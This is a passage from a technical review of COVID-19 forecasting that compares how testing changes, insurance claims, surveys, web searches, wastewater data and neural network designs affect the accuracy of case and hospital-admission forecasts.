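| --- | --- | --- |
| AR model | −10% | 1,215 |
| Volume model | +35% | 1,823 |
| Positivity model | +80% | 2,430 |
| Actual | No change | 1,350 |

This time the AR model is the most accurate, because the relationships that the other two models depend on no longer hold under the new rule. The relationship between tests and cases also changed in New York State. According to the survey *Data-Driven Mathematical Modeling Approaches for COVID-19* (2023), a large increase in tests in late April 2020 found more cases, but after the wave had passed, changes in test volume had almost no effect on the number of positive results. A model fitted to the April data would therefore have made poor forecasts in the summer. Correcting for changes in reporting does not always help either, since one influenza model forecast slightly better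 without such corrections.

Changes in testing can also coincide with changes in mobility. In the countries that Besserve and colleagues studied, test numbers grew exponentially before the first lockdowns and levelled off afterwards. A model could therefore attribute some of the slowdown in cases to reduced mobility when it actually came from the levelling off of tests. *Monitoring the COVID-19 epidemic with nationwide telecommunication data* (2021) checked for this in Switzerland. Falls in mobility still predicted fewer reported cases 10 to 13 days later when the analysis controlled for test numbers, and controlling for positivity barely changed the estimates. However, the paper estimated each canton's tests from the canton's share of the national population, so the check could not detect local differences in testing.

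### The retreat from case counts

From late 2021, many people tested themselves at home, and few of those results reached the authorities. Governments later closed free test sites and stopped encouraging people with mild symptoms to take laboratory tests. The case count then covered a smaller share of infections, which made it more sensitive to changes in testing. A drop of one percentage point in the share detected lowers the count by 4% if the authorities detect 25% of infections, but by 20% if they detect 5%. Forecasters could not use official test volume to correct for these changes, because it did not include most home tests.

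The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped producing its combined case forecasts on 20 February 2023 and its death forecasts on 6 March 2023. It continued to forecast hospital admissions until it stopped accepting submissions in May 2024. In October 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) again included hospital admissions, with about 3,600 expected nationally in the week ending 24 October. Admissions depend less than case counts do on who chooses to take a test, although hospitals' own testing rules still affect them.

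The change in Europe is harder to date. The European hub began in March 2021 with forecasts of cases and deaths for 32 countries (*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*). Its guide for forecasters, *Targets and horizons*, makes hospital admissions the priority but still allows forecasts of cases and deaths, and does not give a date for the change. In November 2023, the ECDC, the EU's disease control agency, expanded the hub into RespiCast, which also covers influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infections.

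Some forecasters still predict COVID-19 cases. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) forecasts both cases and hospital admissions. Its 28-day ranges for cases were too wide, since those meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained 99.5%. Others now forecast test positivity. *EpiGuard* (2026), an AI forecasting system, predicts weekly positivity rates for respiratory infections in China up to four weeks ahead. This avoids forecasting the number of tests, but positivity can still jump when different people start getting tested.

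## Do claims, surveys, web searches and wastewater help more?

Insurance claims, symptom surveys and web searches modestly improved COVID-19 case forecasts in the most careful test of covariates. They lowered the error of a simple AR model by 2.5% to 10% in most US regions. Wastewater is harder to judge because most studies use it to forecast hospital admissions instead of cases, and their results conflict.

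Claims, surveys, web searches and wastewater all measure illness itself, whereas mobility and weather only affect the chance of infection. Someone who falls ill may search for a symptom or see a doctor days before a positive test enters the official count. Infected people also shed virus into the sewers whether or not they get tested, so wastewater data kept their coverage when people switched to home tests.

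### Five indicators, one at a time

McDonald and colleagues, a group centred on Carnegie Mellon University, chose five indicators that should change before or when a positive test is reported. Three come from health insurance claims from US doctors, obtained partly through the claims processor Change Healthcare.

| Indicator | What it measures | Delay in 2020 | Later revisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
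| Change symptoms | Share of outpatient visits mainly about COVID-like symptoms | 3–5 days | Large, for several weeks |
| Change confirmed | Share of outpatient visits with confirmed COVID-19 | 3–5 days | Large, for several weeks |
| Doctor visits | Same as Change symptoms, from other health systems | 3–5 days | Large, for several weeks |
| Facebook survey | Share of people who know someone ill in their community | 2 days | Rare |
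| Google searches | Searches about loss of smell or taste | At least a week | None expected |

The researchers added each indicator separately to the AR model described at the start. This gave six models to compare, which they refitted every day from June to December 2020. The 306 hospital referral regions ranged in population from about 125,000 to more than 10 million. Each model predicted seven quantiles for each horizon from 7 to 21 days, which form a median and three ranges.

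The AR model was a strong baseline, unlike the baselines in many mobility studies. When the researchers refitted it for whole states, it was competitive with the best models on the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, and at short horizons it beat the hub's combined forecast.

### The size of the gains

All six models, including the AR model, had a lower average WIS than the flat-line baseline. The improvement was at most about 20% and shrank to about 10% at the longest horizons. Part of the improvement came from past cases, so the indicators contributed less than these percentages.

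At short horizons, the confirmed-COVID claims and the doctor visits improved most on the AR model. The survey helped most at long horizons. The Change symptoms indicator barely helped, probably because its recent values changed so much as late claims arrived.

In *Supplementary Information for Can Auxiliary Indicators Improve COVID-19 Forecasting and Hotspot Prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues break the results down by region. Each indicator improved the forecasts in most regions, usually by 2.5% to 10%, but made them much worse in a few. The regions that gained most differed from one indicator to another, so a model that combined all five might do better, though the researchers did not test one.

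They also tested whether the average gains could be due to chance. A small p-value in this table means a gain that large would be unlikely if the indicator did not help. The geometric mean gives less weight to a few very large errors.

| Indicator | p-value, ordinary mean of WIS | p-value, geometric mean of WIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook survey | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Doctor visits | 0.092 | 0.032 |
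| Google searches | 0.103 | 0.026 |
| Change confirmed | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| Change symptoms | 0.177 | 0.072 |

With the ordinary mean, only the survey's gain is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. McDonald and colleagues put little weight on such tests because forecasts for neighbouring days and regions are not independent. They rely more on the gains having appeared in several different analyses.

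A second task was to predict *hotspots*, regions where cases would grow by at least 25% in a week. About 27% of region-days qualified. All five indicators, including Change symptoms, generally improved these predictions too, but every model came closer to random guessing at longer horizons.

### What the noise control rules out

Even meaningless extra inputs can stabilize a regression by shrinking the weights on past cases, which makes the forecasts swing less. Statisticians call this effect *implicit regularization*. To check for this, McDonald and colleagues also tested random values as inputs.

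The researchers kept the past cases in each training example but replaced the three indicator values with those from a randomly chosen region and day. None of these fake indicators noticeably improved on the AR model, so implicit regularization does not explain the gains. Penalising large weights did not generally help, which is unsurprising with thousands of examples and at most six inputs.

The control does not show that the real indicators gave early warning, because an indicator can also improve a forecast by providing a second measurement of current case levels. Case counts in a small region are noisy, and a survey from the same week can help show whether a jump is real, which random values from another place and day cannot do.

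The state-level results support this explanation. When the researchers made forecasts for states instead of hospital regions, the AR model ranked in the middle of the indicator models, and only the Google model clearly beat it at every horizon. The researchers suggest that state case counts are less noisy, so a second measurement has less error to correct.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose uncertainty about the epidemic's future course causes a forecast error of 30%, and noise in a region's current case rate adds an independent error of 20%. In a state ten times as large, the noise would be about 6%. A second, equally noisy measurement would halve the variance of the noise.

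| | Region | State |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise in today's case rate | 20% | 6.3% |
| Forecast error with cases alone | 36.1% | 30.7% |
| Forecast error with a second measurement | 33.2% | 30.3% |
| Reduction in error | 8% | 1% |

The second measurement gives no early warning in either column. It still improves forecasts for the region by about as much as McDonald and colleagues found, but hardly improves them for the state.

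### Rising and falling cases

A covariate would be most valuable at the start of a wave, when a model based on past cases tends to forecast too few cases. McDonald and colleagues therefore grouped their forecasts by whether cases were rising, falling or flat at the target date. Cases counted as rising if they had grown by at least 25% in a week, falling if they had dropped by more than 20%, and flat otherwise.

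The indicators helped mainly when cases were flat or falling. When cases were rising, only the Google model beat the AR model on average, and the models with Change symptoms or doctor visits produced some much worse forecasts. A forecaster could not use the indicators only in flat or falling periods, because whether a period counts as rising, flat or falling depends on what happened later.

In falling periods, all six models did worse than the flat line, and the AR model did worst. A plausible reason is that a model fitted to three weeks of growth keeps predicting growth after the peak. The indicators partly corrected this, since their gains in falling periods came with lower forecasts. In rising periods, all six models easily beat the flat line, so the indicators had less obvious error to correct.

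The researchers also measured how far each indicator led cases. For each region and date, they shifted the two series against each other by up to 15 days and added up the significant correlations in which the indicator came first. In Charlotte, North Carolina, for example, doctor visits led cases by three to five days in late September 2020. The indicators led more clearly when cases were flat or falling than when cases were rising. A longer or stronger lead was associated with a larger gain in forecast accuracy mostly when cases were falling.

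Some of the gain after peaks may be possible without any covariate. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, added a single parameter to three univariate models of US hospital admissions. It scales a forecast down as predicted admissions accumulate, to mimic the shrinking number of people who can still catch the disease. This lowered the mean absolute error by 8% to 13% overall and by 19% to 23% during the first Omicron wave. These figures are for admissions, so they are only roughly comparable with those for cases. But if an AR model handled peaks better, adding claims and surveys might improve it less.

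### The Google result

The Google search data are the main evidence that an indicator can improve case forecasts during a rise, but McDonald and colleagues tested them under easier conditions than the other four indicators. They used vintage data for those four, but for Google they used finalized values with no delay, although the real delay was at least a week throughout 2020.

With a week's delay, the latest search data available to the model would have been a week old, so a forecast for 7 days ahead would have relied on searches made at least 14 days before the target date. If searches run about a week ahead of reported cases, the delay cancels that entire lead.

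Google also did not publish these data until early September 2020, almost three months into the test period. The search model gained much of its advantage over the AR model during the rise in July, when nobody outside Google could have made those forecasts.

McDonald and colleagues argue that the delay was Google's choice rather than a property of search data, which need no later revision. The test is therefore a fair estimate of what searches could contribute if Google published them every day, but it does not show what they would have contributed in 2020. The same is true of the state-level results, where only Google's data gave a clear improvement.

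Missing data probably made the search model less accurate. Google adds random noise to protect users' privacy and withholds a value if the noise is too large compared with the number of searches. On average, only 105 of the 306 regions had a value, and the researchers entered zero for the rest. A zero may have indicated that few people were searching, but it could not show a change from week to week.

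The survey is better evidence for a gain that forecasters could have had in practice, because its data arrived after two days and hardly changed afterwards, and its average gain was the least likely to be due to chance. It also improved on the AR model during the July rise and improved hotspot predictions when cases were rising. In October, however, the AR model did better than the indicator models, so even the survey's advantage did not last throughout the seven months.

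### Wastewater and case counts

Laboratories measure how much of the virus's genetic material a sewage sample contains. According to CDC's *Flush with Data*, people shed the most virus in their stool around the time symptoms begin, and wastewater results are often available within a week of sampling. In the earlier estimate, cases took about five days from symptoms to report, so the matching cases may already be in the count when a wastewater result arrives. There is more room for early warning of hospital admissions, because they often follow one to two weeks after symptoms and reports of them can take another week or more to reach CDC.

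Few studies test what wastewater adds to a case forecast. The review *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring* describes a model by Lai and colleagues that predicts cases from wastewater and environmental data. The model beat a naive forecast by 21% at one site and by a negligible amount at the other, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of wastewater.

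*EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) summarises several earlier case forecasts. In one, Zhao and colleagues found that a model with wastewater data predicted Detroit's cases better than ARIMA did between September 2020 and August 2021, but the models differed in type as well as data. Adiga and colleagues add that many such studies covered only one or a few places for a few months early in the pandemic, and often used more frequent sampling than is usual.

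*COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (Alhassan, Karami and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 models and 133 weekly forecasts from March 2022 to September 2024. These univariate models predict the level of virus in wastewater one to four weeks ahead from its previous ten weeks. They don't forecast cases or admissions, so the study provides no evidence about what wastewater data add to a case forecast.

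### German hospital admissions with and without wastewater

Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues (2025) ran the same models with and without wastewater data in *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*. The models forecast the national rate of hospital admissions, not cases, over the next seven days in each of 68 test weeks. The data covered June 2022 to December 2023.

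Wastewater data improved the forecasts only in the two models that use decision trees (random forest and XGBoost), even though its correlation with admissions was 0.81, rising to 0.86 with admissions eight days later. The table gives the average percentage error.

| Model | Without wastewater | With wastewater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARIMA | 4.76% | 5.42% |
| Ridge regression | 8.05% | 8.05% |
| Linear regression | 8.47% | 8.50% |
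| Random forest | 8.54% | 6.62% |
| XGBoost | 8.68% | 7.33% |

Radermacher and colleagues counted none of the differences between versions as significant, because the confidence intervals overlapped. Overlap is a crude test when both versions forecast the same 68 weeks, and a week-by-week comparison might have confirmed the random forest's 22% gain. But even with wastewater data, the random forest was less accurate than ARIMA without it.

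The random forest's error was 6.66% both with wastewater data alone and with wastewater and past admissions together. Wastewater could replace admissions data if hospitals stopped reporting or reported very late. It did not improve the best model because the two datasets largely contained the same information.

The task also left little room for improvement, because the target was a seven-day average, which is easy to predict less than a week ahead. An early signal might help more with forecasts two or three weeks ahead, which the researchers did not test. However, they assumed that wastewater results were available without delay, which favours wastewater.

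### Virginia and a lead that comes and goes

The results in *EpiFlow* are more favourable. Adiga and colleagues forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions, again not cases, up to four weeks ahead in Virginia and its five health regions from October 2021 to December 2023. The wastewater data came from 36 treatment plants that together serve about half the state's population. Most plants took one sample a week, so the researchers smoothed the noisy data.

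Their main model is a *vector autoregression* (VAR), which predicts several series from the recent past of all of them. Its equation for admissions is

$$h_t = c + a_1 h_{t-1} + a_2 h_{t-2} + b_1 v_{t-1} + b_2 v_{t-2} + e_t$$

where $h_t$ is the number of admissions in week $t$, $v_t$ is the wastewater level, $c$ is a constant and $e_t$ is the error. A matching equation predicts wastewater, so the model produces the future values it needs for longer horizons. The researchers refitted it every week on a short window of recent data, usually 10 to 16 weeks.

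They compared this model with ARIMA, which used admissions alone, and with ARIMAX, an ARIMA model that also received forecasts of wastewater. After the US public health emergency ended in May 2023, the VAR with smoothed wastewater had the lowest WIS overall, and it improved on ARIMA fairly consistently across the regions. The paper plots these scores without listing their values. It does list how often the 95% ranges contained the true number four weeks ahead:

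| Phase of the epidemic | Forecasts | ARIMA | ARIMAX with wastewater | VAR with wastewater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surge | 167 | 43.1% | 43.7% | 65.9% |
| Plateau | 28 | 64.3% | 32.1% | 82.1% |
| Decline | 225 | 56.0% | 43.1% | 72.9% |

The VAR's ranges came closest to covering the intended 95% of outcomes. In surges, they covered 23 percentage points more of the outcomes than ARIMA's did, but they were still far too narrow, as a third of outcomes fell outside them.

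It is unclear how much of this gain comes from wastewater. Adiga and colleagues did not report forecasts from the same model without wastewater ($b_1 = b_2 = 0$). The VAR differs from ARIMA in structure as well as data, and it may simply have produced wider, more realistic ranges. ARIMA and ARIMAX are more alike, and adding wastewater to ARIMA made almost no difference in surges and lowered coverage in the other phases. However, errors in the wastewater forecasts may have made ARIMAX less accurate, so this comparison is also inconclusive.

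When the researchers withheld the latest one or two weeks of wastewater data to simulate reporting delays, the VAR became less accurate but still beat ARIMA.

They also tested, in each short window, whether past wastewater data helped explain admissions in a model that already included past admissions. During surges, wastewater mostly led admissions by one or two weeks. In other periods, the link weakened or ran in both directions, and sometimes admissions led wastewater. This may be because people keep shedding virus for some time after infection. After a peak, wastewater still contains virus from earlier infections, while new admissions may already be falling.

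McDonald and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in case forecasts, where most indicators helped least during rises. The studies differ in target, period, region and baseline, so they do not contradict each other. CDC's results for admissions are closer to the Virginia result. In a preliminary analysis of a few places in the 2022–2023 season, adding wastewater data made CDC's forecasts more accurate when the trend was changing, although *Flush with Data* does not give the size of the gain.

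### Why wastewater is hard to use

Wastewater levels from different places are difficult to compare because one sample may represent a few thousand people and another more than a million, and laboratories use different methods. *Lessons from wastewater* (Olesen, 2023) describes how CDC's model gives each site its own adjustment factor and estimates all the factors together, so that estimates for sites with little data can draw on data from the others. According to *wastewater-informed-covid-forecasting*, CDC's code for these forecasts, the agency switched to a model with hospital admissions alone if a state had no recent wastewater data or the data looked unreliable.

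The relationship between virus levels in wastewater and illness also changes over time. In Germany, hospital admissions peaked in September 2022, but virus levels in wastewater peaked in December 2023. *Association between SARS-CoV-2 in wastewater and COVID-19 hospitalizations in three countries, 2022–2024* reports that the same wastewater level was associated with steadily fewer admissions in Denmark, the Netherlands and the United States. If the study used natural logarithms, the decline was about 31% a year in Denmark and the United States and 20% in the Netherlands. Immunity, new variants and changes in hospital reporting could all contribute.

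A model with fixed weights would therefore predict too many admissions after a year or two. Frequent refitting, as in Virginia, adjusts the weights for the drift. But each refit estimates five numbers from only 10 to 16 weekly values, so the weights are imprecise, especially when admissions and wastewater rise and fall together.

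## Do neural networks gain more from extra data than simple models?

Studies so far have not shown that neural networks gain more from extra data than simple models do. A neural network can learn relationships that a linear model misses, such as a drop in mobility preventing more cases when case numbers are high. But an epidemic series of a few hundred days gives the network few examples to learn from, and every extra input makes it easier to fit coincidental patterns.

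In *MiCA*, Guo, Deng and Shen (2026) added the same mobility information to a linear model and to a neural network. Averaged over four disease datasets, the linear model's RMSE fell by 9% and the network's by 2%. For COVID-19 cases, both models' RMSE changed by less than 1%.

### How an LSTM takes in extra series

An LSTM updates its memory at each step of a series. Let $x_t$ be the list of inputs for week $t$, $h_{t-1}$ the network's output for the week before, and $c_t$ the memory. The update is

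$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b), \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, $[x_t, h_{t-1}]$ is the two lists joined end to end, and $W$ and $b$ are weights. The *gates* $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1 that set, respectively, how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. All three gates depend on the same inputs, but each has its own weights.

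Each covariate adds one entry to the input vector $x_t$. Because the gates multiply other values in the network, the effect of mobility can depend on the current number of cases, as it does in the renewal equation but not in the AR model of McDonald and colleagues.

This flexibility requires many more weights. *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence* (Lucas, Vahedi and Karimzadeh, 2021) presents COVID-LSTM, which forecasts cases in US counties and has 64 units in its first layer. Each extra series adds 4 × 64 = 256 weights to that layer, compared with three to the AR model. The whole network has about 54,000 weights.

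### Regions as a graph

A *graph neural network* treats regions as points and the connections between them as links. It turns each region's recent data into a list of numbers, $z_i$, and then mixes in the lists of the linked regions:

$$z_i' = g\Big(W_0 z_i + W_1 \sum_j a_{ij} z_j\Big)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from region $j$ to region $i$, $W_0$ and $W_1$ are weights that all regions share, and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. In the most common version, $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the two regions share a border and 0 otherwise. Link strengths can instead be based on mobility data, so that more travel means a stronger link.

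Many models scale the links between regions so that each region's links add up to 1, which discards the total amount of travel. Suppose 80% of a region's visitors come from a place with 200 cases per 100,000 people and 20% from a place with 50. The weighted average is 170. If a lockdown halves all travel, the shares and the average stay the same, so a network with such links can learn where infections may come from, but not that people are travelling less.

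### Models trained in advance

A time-series foundation model is trained before it receives any data on the epidemic. Chronos-2 was trained on large numbers of artificial series, and Google's TimesFM on a mix of real and artificial ones. To forecast, such a model takes in recent values of the target and any other series it accepts, and gives more weight to the parts that resemble useful patterns from its training.

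An extra data series carries less risk of overfitting when the model doesn't need thousands of weights fitted to a short epidemic. Such a model can still mistake a coincidence in the recent data for a real relationship.

### Why many inputs are risky in a short series

Overfitting is easiest to calculate for a linear regression. With $n$ independent training days, $p$ weights and normally distributed inputs, the expected squared errors are

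$$\text{training days: } \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{p}{n}\right) \qquad \text{new days: } \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise that no model can predict. Suppose that three inputs contain all the useful information, any others are worthless, and $\sigma$ is 1. The table gives the square roots of the expected squared errors.

| Weights | Training days | Error on training days | Error on new days |
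| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| 60 | 100 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

With 100 training days, adding 27 inputs with no predictive value makes the model look 15% better on the training data but 18% worse on new days. With 1,000 training days, the extra inputs do almost no harm.

Neural networks do not follow this formula, because researchers limit overfitting in other ways, for example by stopping training early. But successive days of an epidemic resemble one another, so 100 real days contain less information than the 100 independent days in the example.

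Training on many regions at once provides more examples, but they are not fully independent. When COVID-LSTM made its first test forecast, it had data from thousands of counties but for only about 30 weeks. Most of those counties had been through the same national waves, so their data offered little evidence about how mobility would relate to cases in a new wave.

### Ten series from Hubei

Chen, Paul and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Feasibility of Multivariate Deep Learning Models in Predicting COVID-19 Epidemic*, compared LSTMs with one input to LSTMs with ten, using 125 days of data from Hubei, China, collected from more than 60 official press releases. The extra inputs were other measures of the epidemic, such as deaths, patients in critical condition and people under contact tracing, not mobility, weather or testing data. Each forecast used data from the previous three days.

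The multivariate networks were more accurate one day ahead, but the univariate networks were substantially better at predicting new cases, total cases and new deaths two and three days ahead.

This fits the overfitting explanation, since the training set had only 100 days (80% of 125). Cutting the series into overlapping three-day windows only repeats the same values, though Chen and colleagues suggest that it gave the network more information.

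The results are too unstable to show much more. The researchers tried a simpler and a more complex multivariate network, and neither was consistently better:

| Average error in new cases | 1 day ahead | 2 days ahead | 3 days ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simpler network | 919 | 470 | 1,383 |
| More complex network | 687 | 1,168 | 1,039 |

The simpler network was about twice as accurate two days ahead as one day ahead, which makes no sense unless chance plays a large role. The errors are also strangely large, given that the paper describes testing on the last 20% of the data, when Wuhan's lockdown was over and there were few new cases to forecast. The N-BEATS mobility study and the weather LSTMs described earlier had similar stability problems.

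### COVID-LSTM and the Facebook data

COVID-LSTM has a much larger dataset and a better result. It forecasts weekly cases in US counties from ten series: two based on past cases, six on Facebook data and two on temperature. Four of the Facebook series measure how much people moved around and how many stayed in one place. The other two measure cases in other counties, weighted by how many Facebook friends the county's residents have there. Each forecast is the median of the forecasts from ten separately trained networks, which use ten weeks of all ten series.

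Lucas and colleagues tested the model on 17 weeks from 31 October 2020 to 20 February 2021 and compared it with the combined forecast of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The table gives the mean absolute error in weekly cases per county.

| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest value repeated | 91.1 | 139.6 | 180.1 | 214.6 |
| Hub's combined forecast | 78.8 | 121.9 | 155.4 | 183.3 |
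| COVID-LSTM | 87.3 | 111.0 | 121.5 | 133.2 |

COVID-LSTM's error was 11% higher than that of the hub's combined forecast at one week ahead and 27% lower at four weeks ahead. Lucas and colleagues describe it as the first model to beat the combined forecast on average at any horizon.

The hub's teams had a harder task, however, because they submitted their forecasts before anyone knew the outcome, while Lucas and colleagues ran theirs afterwards. Lucas and colleagues don't mention using case counts as they stood on each forecast date, and they describe downloading counts for the whole period, so their model may have benefited from later corrections. The test also covers only one rise, one peak and one fall.

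The comparison also does not show that the Facebook data helped. Lucas and colleagues did not run the network without those data, so the gain could come from the network's design, the ten weeks of case history or the pooling of counties. Wang, Ngo and colleagues, who include two of the COVID-LSTM researchers, acknowledge in *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) that the earlier work had no ablation.

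Lucas and colleagues tested one set of extra inputs, eight fixed characteristics of each county such as population density, median income and the share of residents over 65. The error of one-week-ahead forecasts rose slightly, from 87.3 to 88.1. They conclude that most of the predictive power came from the case history and the Facebook data together, but the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

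Small design choices mattered more than those eight inputs. When the researchers varied the length of the input series between 6 and 11 weeks, the one-week error ranged from 86 to 97, a wider range than the gap between COVID-LSTM and a forecast that repeats the latest value.

### Hospital admissions in connected states

The later study by Wang and colleagues does include an ablation, although it forecasts hospital admissions instead of cases. Their LSTM predicts daily admissions in each US state up to 28 days ahead from past cases, past admissions and a measure of admissions in other states:

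$$S_{i,t} = \sum_j r_{j,t}\,\frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_k s_{ik}}$$

Here $r_{j,t}$ is the admission rate in state $j$ on day $t$, and $s_{ij}$ measures how likely Facebook users in states $i$ and $j$ are to be friends. The friendship data change only once a year, so they cannot show a sudden drop in travel. The other states' admissions provide the new information each day.

The ablation covers ten weekly forecasts during the Omicron wave, from December 2021 to February 2022. The errors are in daily admissions per state.

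| Model | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- |
| LSTM with admissions in connected states | 65.7 |
| LSTM without them | 78.7 |
| LSTM with admissions and cases in connected states | 127.3 |
| Hub's combined forecast | 108.1 |
| Latest value repeated | 132.3 |

Adding data on admissions in connected states lowered the network's error by 16%. Without that data, the network was already 27% better than the hub, so the data accounts for less than a third of its total advantage. That advantage may be overstated, because Wang and colleagues scored all forecasts against a seven-day average, while the hub's teams were predicting the raw daily numbers.

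Also adding cases in the connected states almost doubled the error, making it larger than the hub's. Most of the increase came after the wave peaked in early January. A much smaller share of reported cases led to hospital admissions during Omicron than before, so the relationship the network had learned between cases and admissions no longer held. Wang and colleagues also tried adding Google search data. It helped slightly while admissions were rising but made the forecasts worse around the peak and during the decline, so the researchers left it out.

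It is unclear why admissions in other states helped. The final forecast is the median of forecasts from 15 networks, and in nine of the ten weeks those forecasts were much closer together when the networks had this input, so part of the gain may come from more stable training. The researchers also did not try simpler weights, such as a plain national average. Omicron peaked in eastern states first, so the national trend alone might have improved forecasts for the rest of the country.

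### Mobility as a map of connections

MiCA, a method by Guo and colleagues, links two regions when changes in one region's mobility regularly come before changes in the other's. It builds a fixed map of these links, using only data from the training period, and adds the map to an existing forecasting model. A learned weight sets how strongly the map influences the forecast, and it starts out small so that an unhelpful map can have little effect.

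They tested two models with and without this addition. DLinear is a linear model that separates the trend from the rest of the series. The other is a slimmed-down version of PatchTST, a neural network. The table shows the change in RMSE, averaged over horizons of 7 to 28 steps (days for COVID-19, weeks for the other two).

| Dataset | DLinear | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 cases, US states | +0.9% | −0.7% |
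| COVID-19 deaths, US states | −17.4% | −3.7% |
| Influenza, US states | −15.2% | −4.2% |
| Dengue, Brazilian municipalities | −4.6% | −0.2% |

The paper reports a 7.5% improvement, averaged over results that include a second error measure. For COVID-19 cases, both changes in the table are smaller than the variation between repeated training runs.

The neural network was already more accurate than DLinear on all four datasets without the extra data, so it had less room to improve. In the German wastewater study, too, the model that improved most was a random forest that started with a much higher error than the best model. A covariate can improve a model's forecasts a lot just because the model had been using past cases poorly.

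As a control, Guo and colleagues also replaced the mobility map with one that links each region only to itself. This kept the extra weights but removed all information about other regions. The neural network's RMSE rose by only 0.5%. If that figure is an average over the same four datasets, about three quarters of the network's 2.2% gain came from the extra weights and not from mobility. DLinear's RMSE rose by 6.1%, so the map mattered more for DLinear.

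Because the map is fixed, the test does not show whether this week's mobility improves next week's forecast. It also uses a single split of the data, with the last 20% for testing.

In the same experiment, some more complex models forecast COVID-19 cases less accurately than a plain AR model. The AR model had an RMSE of 1.07, compared with 1.22 for an LSTM and between 1.15 and 1.23 for three graph networks. For COVID-19 deaths, however, the LSTM was more accurate than the AR model.

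### A graph network with an epidemic model inside

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge-enhanced Spatio-temporal Epidemic Forecasting*, present STOEP, which combines a graph network with a standard epidemic model. The network estimates an infection rate $\beta_n$ for each region and future day. The epidemic model then calculates new cases:

$$\hat{x}_n = \beta_n \sum_m \left(\frac{h_{nm}}{P_m} + \frac{h_{mn}}{P_n}\right) I_m$$

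where $h_{nm}$ is the number of trips from region $n$ to region $m$, $P$ is population and $I_m$ is the number of infected people in region $m$. STOEP predicts future trips from past ones, so it does not need mobility data from after the forecast date.

Ruan and colleagues tested it on COVID-19 in 47 Japanese prefectures, with 539 days of data, and on influenza in 11 Chinese cities. Its RMSE was lower than the best competing model's, by 10.3% for COVID-19 and 11.8% for influenza. But that competitor also used the mobility data, so the difference comes from the models' design.

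The ablations remove parts of STOEP but keep the mobility data. The part that strengthens weak signals with information from other regions made the most difference for COVID-19, lowering RMSE by 5.6%. Another part, which adjusts the mobility links when regions have similar case patterns, lowered RMSE by 8.3% for influenza. This suggests that travel data alone do not fully describe which regions have related epidemics.

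The nearest thing to a test of mobility is a comparison in the same paper between two older models, one that treats each prefecture separately and one that adds travel between them. Adding travel lowered the RMSE for COVID-19 from 617 to 517, or 16%. But STOEP's RMSE was 169, so both older models forecast poorly, and a better model might have gained much less from the same data.

Ruan and colleagues did not include a baseline forecast that repeats the latest value, and their COVID-19 test covers only about ten weeks of one Delta wave. Mobility data can also add many inputs quickly, since travel among 47 prefectures gives 47 × 47 = 2,209 series, for about 400 training days.

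### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

Two large benchmarks from 2026 appear to give opposite results for complex models. In *SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026), most models do worse than a naive forecast that repeats the latest value. In *EpiCastBench* (Panja and colleagues, 2026), the naive forecast has the highest median error, and the foundation models TimesFM and Chronos-2 are the most accurate.

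| | SpatialEpiBench | EpiCastBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Datasets | 11, mostly from the US | 40, from 27 places |
| Test period | Many successive dates, with retraining every 8 steps | A fixed final period of each series |
| Training data | Latest 100 observations | The series up to the test period |
| Models | 11 that link regions, 3 univariate | 15 multivariate, including 2 foundation models |
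| Main measures | RMSE relative to the latest value, and share of forecasts that beat it | Error relative to typical past changes, and RMSE |

The results may disagree mainly because the two naive forecasts differ. Panja and colleagues describe theirs as repeating the last observation, but their numbers do not fit that description. For COVID-19 in the Czech Republic, the naive forecast has an RMSE of 217 cases one week ahead, while most other models have between 0.9 and 2. With so few cases in the test week, repeating the previous day's count could hardly have produced such a large error. Repeating the average of the whole series, including the large waves, could explain it. If so, EpiCastBench does not show that complex models beat a forecast that repeats the latest value.

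The choice of test period also contributes to the difference. Several of the COVID-19 series in EpiCastBench end in 2023 or 2024, when counts were low and changed little. EpiCastBench's main error measure divides each model's error by the average step-to-step change in the training data. In the Czech series, Chronos-2 scores 0.008, so its error was less than 1% of a typical daily change earlier in the pandemic, mostly because counts changed little in the final week. The repeated tests in SpatialEpiBench cover rises, peaks and declines.

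SpatialEpiBench, by contrast, trains its networks on only 80 observations at a time and uses another 20 to decide when to stop training. Doubling the total to 200 lowered the best model's RMSE for US cases from 0.91 to 0.82, but of the other four datasets tested, three showed little or no improvement and one had worse forecasts. SpatialEpiBench also includes no foundation models, so it does not contradict EpiCastBench's finding about them.

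Neither benchmark evaluates mobility, weather or testing data as inputs. EpiCastBench also cannot show whether data from other regions help, because its main comparison does not include univariate and multivariate versions of the same model. TimesFM and Chronos-2 may have done well because they were trained on other series, not because they used several regions at once.

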